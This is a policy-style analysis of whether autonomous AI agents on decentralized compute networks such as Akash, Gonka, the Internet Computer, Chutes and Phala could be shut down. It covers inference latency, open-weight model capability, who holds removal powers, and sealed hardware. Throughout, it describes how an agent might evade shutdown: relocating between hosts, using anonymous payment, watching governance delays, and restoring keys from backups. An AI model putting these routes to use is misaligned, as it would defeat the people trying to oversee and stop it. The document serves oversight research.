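If an agent's model had to write 20,000 tokens of reasoning and code to finish a task, it would take at least 30 minutes on three servers and over 15 hours on 93 gaming cards. An agent that sends a few emails a day and moves money between accounts could tolerate these delays, but they would probably be too long for one trying to break into a network while its defenders respond.

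The delay varies a lot with distance. Tong and colleagues measured 10 milliseconds between data centers, and at that delay the chain of gaming cards could reach about one token a second. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) assumes 100 milliseconds for consumer internet, which would make each token take more than nine seconds.

Published tests mostly use smaller models and better connections than a network of households would have. Tong and colleagues tested their system, Parallax, by running a 32-billion-parameter model on seven gaming graphics cards. On one set of real chatbot conversations, it completed up to 0.40 requests a second, compared with 0.11 for HexGen, an earlier system. The machines were in data centers, although the paper's abstract describes them as volunteer nodes.

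The same paper reports average response times of about 40 milliseconds. That can't be the time for a complete answer, since a 10-millisecond delay on each token would add up to that within a few tokens. The unit may be wrong, so the request counts are better evidence of how well Parallax works.

### More users don't make one agent faster

When a chain of 21 hosts generates a single stream of text, only one host works at a time. A network can use the idle hosts to process other customers' requests. Suppose each host takes 5 milliseconds to compute its part of a token and each hop between hosts takes 30 milliseconds. A token then takes 0.735 seconds, so one customer gets about 1.4 tokens a second. Since each host works on that token for only 5 milliseconds, the chain can serve 147 customers at the same speed, or about 200 tokens a second in total.

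Hosts can increase total throughput further by batching, which means processing several customers' tokens together. Reading the weights from memory usually takes longer than the arithmetic, so a host can read them once and use them for many tokens in little extra time, although each customer's next token doesn't arrive any sooner.

An agent can still benefit if its work divides into independent parts. It could read 50 documents in 50 parallel streams, or 50 agents could share the same chain. A slow split model therefore delays a long series of dependent steps more than it reduces how much a group of agents can do in a day.

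### Guessing ahead

Speculative decoding can speed up a single stream. A small, fast model predicts the next several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. It can do this because checking a token doesn't require waiting for the one before it. The system keeps the predictions before the first mistake. According to *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026), this typically makes a model two to three times as fast without reducing its quality.

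The technique suits split models because several tokens go through the chain in one trip. If the model accepts *k* tokens per trip, the delay per token falls from S × d to about S × d / k. With four tokens accepted per trip, the 21-stage chain could reach 6.3 tokens a second instead of 1.6, and the 93-stage chain 1.4 instead of 0.36. These figures exclude the time spent guessing and computing.

Song, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Speculative Decoding in Decentralized LLM Inference*, tested a version of this in Parallax. Their system accepted up to about four tokens per round and ran up to 2.6 times as fast as without guessing. Part of the gain came from checking less important tokens, such as punctuation, less strictly. But the models had only eight billion parameters, and the four to eight machines used InfiniBand, a data-center network far faster than the internet. Guessing should help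 more when network delays are long, so the speedup may be larger for distant hosts, but the test doesn't show that a trillion-parameter model would work well across 21 homes.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Pipeline Decoding*, go further by feeding a new guess into the first stage while earlier ones are still in later stages. Several tokens of the same text then move through the chain together, so fewer hosts sit idle. This gets harder as the chain gets longer, because the system has to throw away whatever follows a wrong guess. If each guess had an independent 80% chance of being right, 21 guesses in a row would all be right less than 1% of the time. Yu and colleagues report their clearest gains with a moderate number of stages.

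A peer-to-peer network may leave authorities with no obvious place to intervene, but an agent running one of the largest open-weight models on such a network would currently be much slower. Until that changes, an agent that needs fast responses from a leading model is likely to use servers in a few data centers, which are easier to find than 93 households. An agent that can manage with a small model avoids this problem because it needs only one graphics card.

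### Carrying a model or buying its output

An agent can run its own copy of a model's weights on machines that it or its operator rents, or it can buy inference from somebody else, and the choice affects who can stop it.

An agent that carries its own model weights doesn't depend on a seller that could cut it off or read its requests. But each time it moves, the new host needs a copy of the weights. For K3.1 Pro, that is 1,400 gigabytes, which takes 31 hours to transfer at 100 megabits a second, or about 19 minutes at a data center's 10 gigabits a second. If the model is open-weight, the agent can download it from a public site instead of sending its own copy, but then it depends on that site or others that have the same files.

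A carried model also costs the same whether the agent uses it or not. At the March 2026 price of $2.35 an hour for an H100, three servers with eight H100s each would cost about $1,350 a day. *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, reports that Moonshot AI charges $2 per million tokens sent to K3.1 Pro and $10 per million tokens the model writes. An agent that sent a million tokens and received a million each day would pay $12. Carrying the model makes sense only if many agents share it, or if the agent's backers care more about independence than price.

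An agent that buys inference has much less to move and can relocate in minutes. But the seller can stop serving it, and may notice from its requests that something is wrong. How much this helps with a shutdown depends on the model. Only a closed model's developer and its chosen partners can sell its output, so an agent that depends on such a model has very few possible sellers. Any company with enough hardware can offer an open-weight model if the license permits. If one seller closes an agent's account, the agent may find the same model at another, where its prompts and routines will still work. On Gonka no company can close the account, so authorities would need the hosts' help to cut the agent off.

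An agent could also combine the two approaches by buying inference on a more capable model and keeping a small model for emergencies. Closing its accounts would then make it less capable without stopping it. Whether this backup is good enough depends on what the small model can do, including whether it can find a new seller.

### How far behind open-weight models are

An agent that carries its own weights has to use an open-weight model unless somebody steals or leaks a closed one. Open-weight models are a few months behind closed ones. Raschka took the best open-weight models' scores on 3 December 2026 and checked when a publicly available closed model had first matched each one. K3.1 Pro's score had been reached 93 days earlier by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and Ergo was 177 days behind.

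Other measures agree fairly well. The gap has averaged four months since January 2026 on Epoch AI's index of general ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can finish. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a gap of six to seven months in hacking and other cybersecurity work.

The true gap may be larger, because developers can tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis written after DeepSeek R1's release in January 2025, compared results on 17 tests. Open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones.

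K3.1 Pro's results show a similar contrast. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. But it came only 13th in Agent Arena, which ranks models by how well they serve real users in long tasks (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). None of these comparisons include AI companies' unreleased models.

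An agent that is a few months behind can still do harm. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 experiment with GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model for cybersecurity. When Firefox's developers fix a security flaw, the fix becomes public before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. An agent that could do this might break into computers to run on, or sell the attacks to pay for compute.

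Developers can try to make a model less dangerous before they publish its weights. Moonshot AI says it cut hacking data from K3.1 Pro's training (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). This may help, but anyone who has the weights can train the model further and restore some of those skills. The developer also can't recall the weights if a problem emerges after release.

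If a new closed model can do something dangerous, companies and governments may have three to seven months before an agent with open weights can do the same, and they can use the closed model to help them prepare. But an agent that keeps running can switch to newer open-weight models as they appear, so it could grow more capable without anyone changing its software.

Growing model size may slow this down. Huxiu reports that Moonshot AI plans to make its next flagship model larger, which would leave fewer machines able to run it. The company is also working on a cheaper version in its "Flash" line. If the best small models improve as quickly as the largest ones, an agent on a single gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory will soon be about as capable as the agents that need a rack of servers today.

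### Training new models is much harder

Decentralized networks can also train models, but so far only small ones by the standards of leading companies. In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest decentralized training runs had used about a thousandth of the computing power that went into training leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. The computing power of decentralized runs was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for leading models. At those rates, decentralized runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that the networks can attract enough hardware to do so this decade.

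Training can be less affected by network delay than running a model split across sites, because each site can hold a complete copy of the model, train it alone for a while and then exchange updates with the others. In the INTELLECT-1 training run, sites computed for 38 minutes at a time and then spent 7 minutes exchanging updates. A 100-millisecond delay is negligible on that scale, but running a split model adds that delay at every hop between sites, for every token.

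Rahman used a simulation to estimate what a determined developer could train across many small sites with 100-megabit connections. Training would cost about three times as much as in one data center. A run of 10²⁵ calculations, somewhat less than Rahman's figure for GPT-4, would take about $31 million of hardware at 34 sites. The simulation draws on real experiments, including the training of Covenant's 72-billion-parameter model, in which 94.5% of the time went to computing and the rest to communicating. But it extrapolates well beyond the largest decentralized run anyone has completed.

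Others think governments have less to fear. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the regulation of computing power, told the newsletter Transformer that only about a dozen companies own enough hardware to train a leading model, even across several locations. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* adds that this could change as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its scores. Much of that work is running the model, and the machines need to exchange updates less often.

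Who can train a leading model matters less for shutdown than it may seem, because an agent needs only an existing model. Training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token of training text, and leading models learn from trillions of tokens. Running a model takes about two calculations per active parameter for each token it handles, or about 200 billion per token for K3.1 Pro. An agent using that model to handle a million tokens a day would need about 8 × 10¹⁹ calculations a year. Rahman's figure for training GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵, enough to run that agent for more than 800,000 years.

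Decentralized training would become more important if companies stopped publishing their weights or governments forbade it. Mozilla notes that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban would keep new models from agents that hold their own copies of the weights, but people have already downloaded K3.1 Pro, and an agent could keep running it as long as someone supplied about 18 H100s.

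## Who can remove a workload, and who does

Whoever supplies an agent's processors can withdraw them. Several parties who own no processors can also stop some or all of the agent's work, such as the company behind a network's website, the developers of its software, the token holders who vote on its rules, the issuer of the token the agent pays with, and the seller of its model's output. These parties differ in how much they can stop, how fast they can do it, and whether the agent can continue on another host.

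### What one host can do

The host can usually shut down a workload fastest. On Akash, the shutdown takes effect immediately, but the customer can take the unspent deposit to another host, who has no duty to honor the first host's decision and may never hear of it.

Dispersed, a GPU network within the larger Render Network, lets a host cut off a customer immediately if it merely suspects the customer of using its machine for anything but an authorized job (*User Terms of Service*, 2026). The customer also waives any claim for the resulting losses, so the host faces little risk if its suspicion is wrong.

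On the Internet Computer, a host can't stop an application by itself. The network runs whole applications on a blockchain, each on several machines with different owners at once. The DFINITY Foundation, which develops the network, explains in *Nintendo Incident* that a host can switch off its own machine and give up its pay, but the application keeps running on the others.

A Gonka host that refused to serve an agent would also achieve little alone, because other hosts can serve the agent's requests. It may even lose collateral, because Gonka's published downtime penalties make no exception for hosts that go offline to avoid serving a harmful customer.

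### Agents that run on several hosts at once

Olas is a project for building agents that several operators run together. Its *Threat model* describes such an agent as multiple instances of the same program, each on an operator's machine. Operators lock up a deposit on a blockchain for each instance. If an instance misbehaves, the others can submit proof to the blockchain, and its operator loses the deposit. The agent is typically guaranteed to run as long as no more than a third of its instances are malicious.

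An agent with ten instances could therefore lose three and keep going, assuming a switched-off instance is no worse than a malicious one. No single host could stop it. But because the agent needs enough of its instances working together, persuading four of the ten operators to switch theirs off might stop it, whereas ten independent copies of an ordinary agent would take ten separate takedowns.

Olas also gives each agent an owner, who sets it up and can shut it down. The owner locks up a deposit too, as an incentive to release the operators' deposits at the end of the agent's life. An agent can thus run on many strangers' machines while its owner keeps the ability to shut it down. This design has a weakness, because it relies on the owner acting honestly. It protects the agent against bad operators but gives outsiders no way to overrule an owner who wants the agent to do harm.

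### Websites, gateways and schedulers

Customers often reach a network through a company's website, and the company can close their accounts. This is less effective when customers have another way to reach the network. For example, an agent that lost access to Akash Console could use its own key to send orders directly to the blockchain, and the hosts would still receive them.

Ordinary web browsers reach applications on the Internet Computer through gateways called boundary nodes. DFINITY runs some of these and can stop serving an application through them at any time. The Internet Computer Wiki's *Content Filtering via Boundary Nodes* notes that DFINITY's filter doesn't apply to other people's gateways, which anyone can set up under their own policy, or to software that uses the network's own protocol. A blocked agent would lose visitors but keep its program, memory and money.

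Whoever runs the scheduler, which decides which machine each job runs on, has much more control over workloads. On Akash, no company does this, because hosts bid for jobs. io.net schedules jobs on its own servers, and according to Own Your Mind, the compute network would stop if those servers went down. If so, io.net could presumably end a customer's jobs on every machine and refuse to place them again.

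Dispersed openly claims the power to terminate jobs. When it does so, it emails the customer and gives a refund if it had no cause. It can also suspend a customer's access to the whole network without warning. Customers must keep a card, gift code or similar payment method on file, so an agent would need a new account and perhaps a new card to return.

Akash's plan to recruit households through Homenode may include a central point of control. Owners of suitable gaming cards join a regional cluster instead of dealing with customers directly, and must give their name, email address and wallet address. Akash's *Terms of Service* (2026) for Homenode allows Overclock Labs to close an owner's account and disconnect the device at its own discretion, without notice. The clause is aimed at owners who fake their hardware or perform badly. But if Overclock Labs can remove a household's card from the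 network, it can probably also remove an agent running on it, without having to contact each household.

### Developers and voters

Developers can change what everyone else can do by changing the software. For instance, Overclock Labs could add a removal tool to Akash's software, but hosts would have to install it, and any change to the blockchain's rules would need a vote.

A network-wide upgrade to Akash can take more than two weeks even when nearly everyone agrees. TokenPost reports that voting on Akash's new payment system opened on 6 March 2026 and closed a week later with 99.7% in favor, and that the change took effect on 23 March. Those 17 days don't include the time to write and test the code, while an agent can get a new lease in five minutes. But a rule enforced by every host's software would leave the agent nowhere to run on Akash, which no single host can achieve.

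The voters also pay for much of the development. In *Core Engineering* (2026), Overclock Labs asks them for $292,581 for work it did in the second quarter. The voters could fund better removal tools the same way.

Gonka's voters can withdraw a model, but only for all customers at once. This is a blunt way to stop one agent, because every other customer would lose the model while the agent switched to another one on the same network. A proposal to withdraw a model would also fail if too few hosts voted or if enough of them used a special veto.

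The Internet Computer has a more precise tool, a vote to delete one named application from all the machines that run it. Of the powers described so far, only this one targets a single program and binds every host without depending on a company's scheduler.

### The issuer of the payment token

An agent that can't pay for compute eventually stops, so whoever issues its money may be able to stop it. Companies that issue dollar-backed tokens can freeze them in a customer's wallet. Until March 2026, Akash's customers paid with one such token, a version of USDC moved from another blockchain. According to TokenPost, they now pay with ACT, a token that the network's own software creates and that can't be transferred.

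The change was meant to raise demand for Akash's main token, but it also meant that leases no longer used a company's token. Freezing the agent's dollars could still stop it from buying more ACT, but wouldn't affect the ACT already in escrow, which could last for weeks. Once that ran out, moving to another host wouldn't help the agent, because that host would also need to be paid.

In spring 2026, no exchange listed Gonka's coin, and Gonka described running a host as the main legitimate way to get it. To pay for the network's models, an agent would have had to run suitable hardware itself or find someone willing to send it coins.

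### The seller of inference

Chutes, a Delaware corporation, sells inference through a Bittensor subnet. Its *Terms of Service* (2026), last updated on 1 November, allow it to suspend an access key or close an account, and to stop offering a model at any time. An agent that relied on Chutes would then have to find another seller.

Some of Chutes' models don't run on its subnet. The models labeled confidential run in sealed hardware that independent hosts supply, but another company's inference platform may serve the rest, possibly from Asia. That company can have Chutes cut off a customer without notice. A customer who chose Chutes because it was decentralized could therefore be sending every request to an ordinary AI company.

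Chutes also lets customers deploy their own programs, which it calls User Chutes. Chutes can remove any program that it reasonably believes poses a risk to "the Platform, the Network, or any person". This covers a dangerous agent even if no one has yet identified a law it has broken.

### Three things that people call moderation

"Moderation" on these networks can mean filtering a model's answers, ending a workload or barring a customer. A service may do one of these without the others, and arguments about whether the networks moderate often confuse them.

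Filtering changes what a model tells its user. The companies that serve some of Chutes' models may block or alter answers with their own safety systems. A filter might prevent an agent from getting help with a computer virus, but the agent would keep running and could ask another model. Venice, by contrast, gives its models default instructions meant to produce "uncensored" responses. It is unclear from those instructions whether Venice would cut off a customer who was using its models to attack hospitals.

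If a host ends a workload but takes no action against the customer, the customer may start the program again right away. On Akash, it could even run on the same host again, because hosts bid without knowing what they will run.

Barring a customer is meant to prevent this, but it works only as well as the service can recognize the customer. Chutes requires accurate account information and forbids people to open extra accounts to get around a ban. It also accepts Bittensor's token and gives each account a deposit address that works without a visit to the website, so a program could top up its own account. AkashChat, a chat service that runs on Akash, has a weaker version of the same problem. Akash's *Terms of Service* (2025) for AkashChat allow anonymous use at a limited rate, with users distinguished by internet address, which is easy to change.

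The table compares the published rules. A dash means unknown, so the network may well have a rule. A host or company without a published rule may still act on a complaint.

| Service | What it forbids | What it knows about the customer | Who handles complaints | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akash marketplace | Each host sets its own policy | A blockchain account | The host, if anyone | Host closes the lease |
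| AkashChat | Illegal use, malware, spam, impersonation | A login, or only an internet address | AkashChat | Account suspension |
| Dispersed | Anything except authorized computing jobs | An account and a payment method | – | Ends the job, suspends access |
| io.net | – | A prepaid balance, filled by card or cryptocurrency | – | – |
| Gonka | No content rule found | A wallet | – | Voters can withdraw a model |
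| Chutes | Malware, hacking, fraud, weapons, child abuse and more | Account details, plus a card or a crypto deposit | Chutes, by email | Removes programs, suspends keys and accounts |
| Phala | – | – | – | – |
| Venice | – | Nothing, if the customer pays in cryptocurrency without an account | – | – |
| Internet Computer, through DFINITY's gateways | Violent or abusive content, illegal goods, phishing, copyright violations | Nothing that identifies the owner | DFINITY | Stops serving the application |

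The entry for Venice relies on Hu and Long.

These rules are mostly about harm to other people. Chutes' general list of prohibited uses comes closest to addressing autonomy. It bans automated decisions about things like credit and jobs without meaningful human review, and it bans running systems whose failure could kill someone. But it doesn't ban an agent merely because nobody can switch it off. Someone who wanted such an agent removed would probably have to show that it was hacking, defrauding people or breaking some other rule.

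Removal also depends on someone reporting the workload. Chutes doesn't monitor all use of its platform or review requests in advance, and it promises only to look into "reasonably substantiated" reports. With its confidential models, customers can use an encryption mode that prevents Chutes' own software from reading their messages. Chutes could still close the account, but it would need evidence from another source.

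### Nintendo and the Internet Computer

The best-documented attempt to remove an application from one of these networks involved a Super Mario 64 emulator. Someone put it on the Internet Computer on 27 November 2021 so that people could play the Nintendo game in a web browser. Nintendo's automated search found the emulator and traced a gateway's internet address to a data center. The gateway's owner received a copyright notice and contacted DFINITY on 6 December.

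DFINITY announced in a thread on the network's forum, Alexa Smith's *Upcoming proposal and discussion on content moderation* (2021), that token holders would vote on whether to delete the application. The foundation planned to abstain. Early in the vote, one participant counted 5.2 million votes for deletion and about 6,200 against, and wondered who had cast the 5.2 million.

Supporters of deletion thought the network had to respect the law if it wanted ordinary people and businesses to use it. They also worried that hosts might comply with notices by leaving, which would weaken a network of close to 400 active machines. One participant pointed out that open-source programmers rely on copyright law themselves, so ignoring Nintendo's rights would be a double standard.

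Opponents replied that the game was doing no real harm, and that giving in to the first complaint would make the network's promise to resist censorship look silly. A government could threaten the hosts in its territory to get rid of an application it disliked. A rich company could buy enough tokens to vote its critics off the network. Several people said they didn't know enough about copyright to judge the claim.

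A DFINITY employee, speaking personally in Smith's thread, described what might happen if the voters refused. Hosts typically rent a few racks in someone else's data center. If a host didn't respond, Nintendo could ask the data center to unplug the machines and wouldn't have to sue anyone. The employee expected that the network could lose all its American machines this way within a few weeks.

The application's owner took the game down, so none of this happened. DFINITY then dropped its plan to abstain and voted against deletion to make sure the now harmless application stayed up. This suggests that its vote was large enough to decide the outcome, or at least that DFINITY thought it was. One foundation may therefore decide removals in practice, even on a network where token holders vote on them.

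The case ended well because the owner cooperated. DFINITY didn't know who the owner was and couldn't write to them, but they evidently noticed the fuss. The most worrying agents, such as those whose developers had given up control or whose owner had died, would have no one to do this, and the voters would have to decide.

Keeping material off the network could also have required repeated votes. The DFINITY Foundation admitted that little besides a minimum fee would stop someone from putting deleted material back, and that removal "would likely become a game of whack-a-mole". One forum member had already joked about hosting the video game again and giving up control of it so that nobody could take it down. Participants worried that a larger network might face hundreds or thousands of removal votes a day. A single agent that could copy itself might make that many votes necessary.

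Some participants thought the vote was too quick, so token holders soon raised the minimum voting period to four days. This makes sense for a copyright dispute, where a hasty deletion could destroy somebody's property, but it is a long time to wait if an agent is emptying bank accounts. DFINITY was also looking into ways to suspend an application instead of deleting it, which would suit an emergency better because voters could undo a mistake.

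The community settled on filtering at the gateways. According to DFINITY's *Boundary Nodes*, the foundation wrote its code of conduct to deal with incidents like Nintendo's. DFINITY's *Code of Conduct icp0.io (ic0.app) Boundary Nodes* lets the gateway operator decide whether to block an application. DFINITY can't identify the owners to warn them, so they learn of a block only when they try to open their own application. They can appeal through a form on the blocked page, according to DFINITY's *Appealing a Violation of the Code of Conduct*. DFINITY apparently expects to block applications often enough to need a form.

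This did more to solve the hosts' legal problem than to stop harmful software. DFINITY can act within minutes, and most people will never see what it has blocked. But a malicious program that doesn't need visitors would keep running on all the same machines.

### Removals that leave no trace

The Nintendo case wasn't about an AI agent, and it didn't end in a removal. Evidence on whether hosts remove malware, hidden mining programs and illegal material is harder to find, even though these are the most obvious things to remove. DFINITY promises in *I came across a malicious website or scam on the Internet Computer* to investigate reports and take malicious sites off its domains. Chutes promises to close the accounts of repeat offenders, and it reports apparent child sexual abuse material to the American clearinghouse for such cases, as the law requires. These commitments don't show how often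 either organization has acted on them.

Hosts have even less reason to publicize what they remove. If an Akash host found a customer's container attacking other computers and stopped it, the customer would know, but nobody else would need to. A public record of removals might also scare off honest customers. The lack of published cases therefore doesn't show that hosts tolerate everything.

A provider can easily ban hacking in terms that customers accept without reading, but it may not enforce the ban. Chutes' terms are unusually detailed, but they were barely a month old in early December 2026 and contain little information about how quickly its staff respond to abuse reports, especially outside working hours.

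### What Akash has changed in 2026

Since 4 March 2026, Akash has recorded on its blockchain why a lease ended, so anyone could in principle count how often hosts close leases and why. None of the four reason codes covers misuse, so the record wouldn't distinguish the removal of a dangerous agent from an ordinary business decision. Adding a fifth code for abuse would be a small change and would also let hosts warn each other.

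Two of the year's other changes protect customers from hosts. One is the notice period for closing a lease, which Overclock Labs calls resource reclamation. The other is host verification, which will let customers choose hosts by how well the network has checked them but doesn't check the customers.

Verification may still make removals easier as a side effect. A verified host would presumably be easier to identify and contact than an anonymous one, and the network could verify only hosts that answer complaints. But customers choose whether to require a verified host, so an agent trying to avoid removal could pick unverified ones.

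The only proposed change aimed at harmful workloads is still a draft. In *Provider Content Moderation*, Murty (2024) suggests that the community maintain a database of known offensive applications, sorted by region. Each host could edit the list to suit its own policy, and its software would check customers' applications against it. The stated motive is to protect hosts' reputations. Murty estimated that the tool would be ready by 31 December 2026.

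A host that removes an agent currently has no standard way to tell other hosts, which might then run the same agent. A shared database of removed agents could help prevent this by informing many hosts at once. The host that wins the bid to run an agent could check the database before starting it.

Even if every host used the list, it would cover only applications that somebody had already reported, and the draft doesn't explain how to recognize one whose name or packaging had changed. Not every host would use it, either. If 55 of the 61 hosts that Akash had in June adopted the list without changes, an agent could still try the other six, though they might have no suitable GPU. Overclock Labs has had so many of the network's GPUs under contract that its decision about the list could matter more than the decisions of many small hosts.

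### How far one removal reaches

The skeptics have good support here, because every network covered has somebody who can act against an agent, and often several people who can do so independently. If an agent runs on Akash and uses Chutes for its model, the host could shut down its machine, Chutes could cut off its model, and the data center could cut its network connection.

Hu and Rong can reply that these people's decisions mostly don't bind anyone else, so a workload refused by one host or banned from Chutes may still run elsewhere. On Akash and the Internet Computer, the faster powers reach only part of the network, and changing things for every host takes days or weeks of voting. An agent that can move in five minutes can stay ahead of that process, at least until the vote ends.

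The second argument applies to some networks better than others, because it assumes that no one party can remove a workload from all the hosts. That assumption is false for Dispersed, however many people own the machines, because its operator can end a job and shut the customer out of the whole network at once. It is probably false for io.net for the same reason. It seems to be true for Akash, at least formally. For the Internet Computer, it depends on how large a share of the votes DFINITY still controls.

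One network's decision to ban an agent doesn't bind other networks, just as Amazon's decisions don't bind Microsoft, so an agent banned by Dispersed could still go to Akash. Akash differs in that an agent removed by one host may be able to stay on the network by moving to another, because no rule requires the other hosts to refuse it. But Akash has so few hosts that informal cooperation could make up for the missing rule. To act on a warning, the hosts would need to be able to tell which of their customers was the agent, which is harder when the workload is encrypted.

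## What sealed hardware hides and what it cannot prevent

A host that receives a warning about a dangerous agent can normally find it by looking at what its customers are running. A trusted execution environment prevents this by encrypting the customer's software and data even while they are in use. Hu and Rong think that if an agent is protected this way on a decentralized network, there may be nobody able to obey an order to end it, "not because of defiance, but because of architectural impossibility". They are right that the hardware can hide a great deal from the host, but the host can still switch the machine off.

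### How a machine keeps secrets from its owner

On an ordinary rented server, the host's administrator can read any program's memory. Newer server processors from Intel and AMD can instead run a customer's software in a sealed virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer inside the real one. The processor creates an encryption key that never leaves the chip and uses it to encrypt whatever the sealed machine writes to memory. An administrator who copies that memory gets only scrambled data.

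Encryption alone would achieve little if the administrator could secretly load altered software. As the software starts, the processor therefore computes a hash of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character. The processor puts the hash in a report, called an attestation, and signs it with a key that the chipmaker has certified. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) explains that a remote customer can use the attestation to confirm that the hardware is genuine, with known firmware and the expected code, before sending any sensitive data. On Akash, the customer sends a random number with each request and the processor includes it in the report, so a host can't pass off an old report as a new one.

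The customer, or an automatic key service, then checks the hash against a list of approved software and releases secrets only if the hash matches. Phala, the confidential cloud that hosts Spore.fun's agents, describes this step in *Deploying with Onchain KMS*. The customer's computer encrypts the agent's settings before sending them, so Phala and the host see only encrypted text. Only the sealed machine can decrypt the settings, once the key service has released the matching key.

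An agent can also create its wallet key inside the sealed machine. If the software has no way to export the key, the person who launched the agent never sees it and can't spend the agent's money or sign in its name.

The main processor's encryption doesn't extend to a graphics processor, which has its own memory. Nvidia's H100 and later models have their own confidential mode. Akash Network's *Confidential Compute via Kata Containers*, a specification completed in July 2026, explains that in this mode the two chips agree on a key and encrypt all data that passes between them. The H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory, on the assumption that memory inside the chip's package is physically secure. The customer has to check a separate report for each graphics processor, in addition to the main processor's report.

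Confidential mode slows models only slightly. Allen and colleagues put the slowdown at under 7% for a model with eight billion parameters and near zero for one with 70 billion. Loading a model takes longer because an H100 in this mode receives only about 4 gigabytes a second, but filling all 80 gigabytes of its memory still takes only about 20 seconds.

The largest models are harder to hide because H100s in the same server exchange data over links that confidential mode doesn't encrypt. An agent running Kimi K3.1 Pro on 18 or more H100s could therefore expose part of the model's computation. Nvidia's newer Blackwell processors encrypt these links.

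### Why the host can still pull the plug

Security engineers distinguish secrecy (outsiders can't read the data), integrity (they can't alter the data or the program) and availability (the system keeps running). Sealed hardware is designed to provide secrecy and integrity. Allen and colleagues associate availability with blockchains instead, and note that administrators can still shut down the servers AI agents run on. Forough and colleagues list nine security goals for sealed agents, from hiding the model's weights to proving where a message came from, but keeping the agent running isn't one of them.

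This is hardly an oversight. A cloud company would not want processors that kept it from removing a customer who had stopped paying.

zkSecurity's *Phala dstack*, an audit of the software that runs Phala's sealed machines, shows how a host can end one. The component that creates, suspends and terminates sealed machines runs on the host's own system, outside the encrypted part. A host can use it without being able to read anything inside. The host can also cut the network connection, which leaves the agent computing but unable to reach its accounts or any model that runs elsewhere.

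On Akash, a sealed workload runs under an ordinary lease, which the host can close.

So if Hu and Rong mean that nobody can end an individual copy, they are wrong. To be beyond shutdown, the agent would have to restart elsewhere after a host ended it.

### What an agent needs to come back

Sealed hardware by itself makes an agent harder to revive after a shutdown. *Dstack* (Zhou, Wang and Yin, 2025) explains that a sealed machine normally encrypts its saved data with a key derived from one particular chip, so no other chip can decrypt the data, even if it runs identical software. If the host withdraws that machine, the agent permanently loses its memory and wallet key unless it has arranged another way to recover them. An agent on ordinary hardware may be easier to revive because anyone with access can copy its files.

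Zhou and colleagues, who work for Phala, think this dependence on one chip makes censorship possible. Their system, dstack, uses a separate key service that gives each application a key based on its code and settings. A new sealed machine with the same approved software can request the key, decrypt a backup and continue running the application. *TEE-Bound VRF with Hardware-Agnostic Key Management* proposes a random-number service built on dstack and claims that backup machines will rebuild a crashed machine's key in seconds.

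To restart, an agent that relies on sealed hardware needs a recent backup, a service that will release its keys, money for another lease and a host with the right hardware. Each of these gives someone a chance to intervene. For example, whoever stores the backup can delete it, and the agent might then restart with its keys but without its memories.

How easily someone could block the key service depends on how it stores its main key. In dstack's simpler design, every server has a full copy, so the service keeps running as long as one server does. The alternative splits the key among *n* servers, any *t* of which can use it together. A thief then has to break into *t* servers, while someone who wants to block the service has to take *n* − *t* + 1 offline. With nine servers and *t* set to five, both numbers are five. Raising *t* to seven makes theft harder, but losing three servers is then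 enough to stop the service.

Refusing keys to one application is more precise than taking the whole service offline, which would hurt every customer who depended on it. According to Phala's *KMS and Key Delivery*, the key service uses lists in smart contracts to determine whether a workload is trustworthy enough to receive keys. Removing software from these lists requires several people's signatures and a waiting period, and the blockchain records every change publicly, according to Phala's *On-chain Governance Model*.

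Lit Protocol's *Onchain KMS* describes how Chipotle, a service that the cryptography project runs on dstack, gets its keys. Each time Chipotle's sealed machine starts, two contracts have to approve it before it receives them. Lit's signers control one contract, which lists approved versions of Chipotle. A group that Phala controls holds the other, which lists approved operating systems and key servers. Phala's group could presumably keep Chipotle from restarting by removing its operating system from the list, but every other application using that system would also be unable to restart.

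A copy that is already running received its keys when it started, so refusing keys doesn't stop it. If the host ends that copy after the key service has withdrawn its approval, the shutdown may be final. Otherwise, a new copy may soon be running elsewhere. The waiting period is a drawback because anyone watching the blockchain, including the agent, would learn of the plan before it took effect.

A builder can avoid Phala's key service by having dstack generate and store keys on the sealed machine itself, but that brings back the dependence on one machine. The key service's code is open source, so a builder could also run a private version of the service, but its servers would need hosts too.

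Chipmakers can't look inside a sealed machine, but they might be able to keep an agent from restarting. Before a workload with a sealed graphics processor starts on Akash, a program compares the processor's measurements with reference files from Nvidia. If the check fails, the workload starts but can't use the graphics processor. The same would presumably happen to new sealed workloads if Nvidia stopped supplying the files. Nvidia seems very unlikely to do that to stop one agent, because it would affect every customer. Zhou and colleagues still worry that hardware makers "can become vectors for censorship or control".

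### How few sealed machines there are

An agent that requires sealed hardware can't use most of the hosts on a network like Akash. Greg Osuri, Akash's chief executive, announced the sealed-hardware option in the summer of 2026. A customer adds one line to the deployment file, and only hosts with suitable hardware can bid. But Osuri warns in *Confidential Compute Comes to Akash* that capacity is at an early stage and that customers may receive no bids.

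Akash hasn't published how many of its graphics processors can run in confidential mode, and software support may limit the number. When Akash last updated its specification in June, Nvidia's tools did not yet fully support sealed graphics processors on machines with Intel chips.

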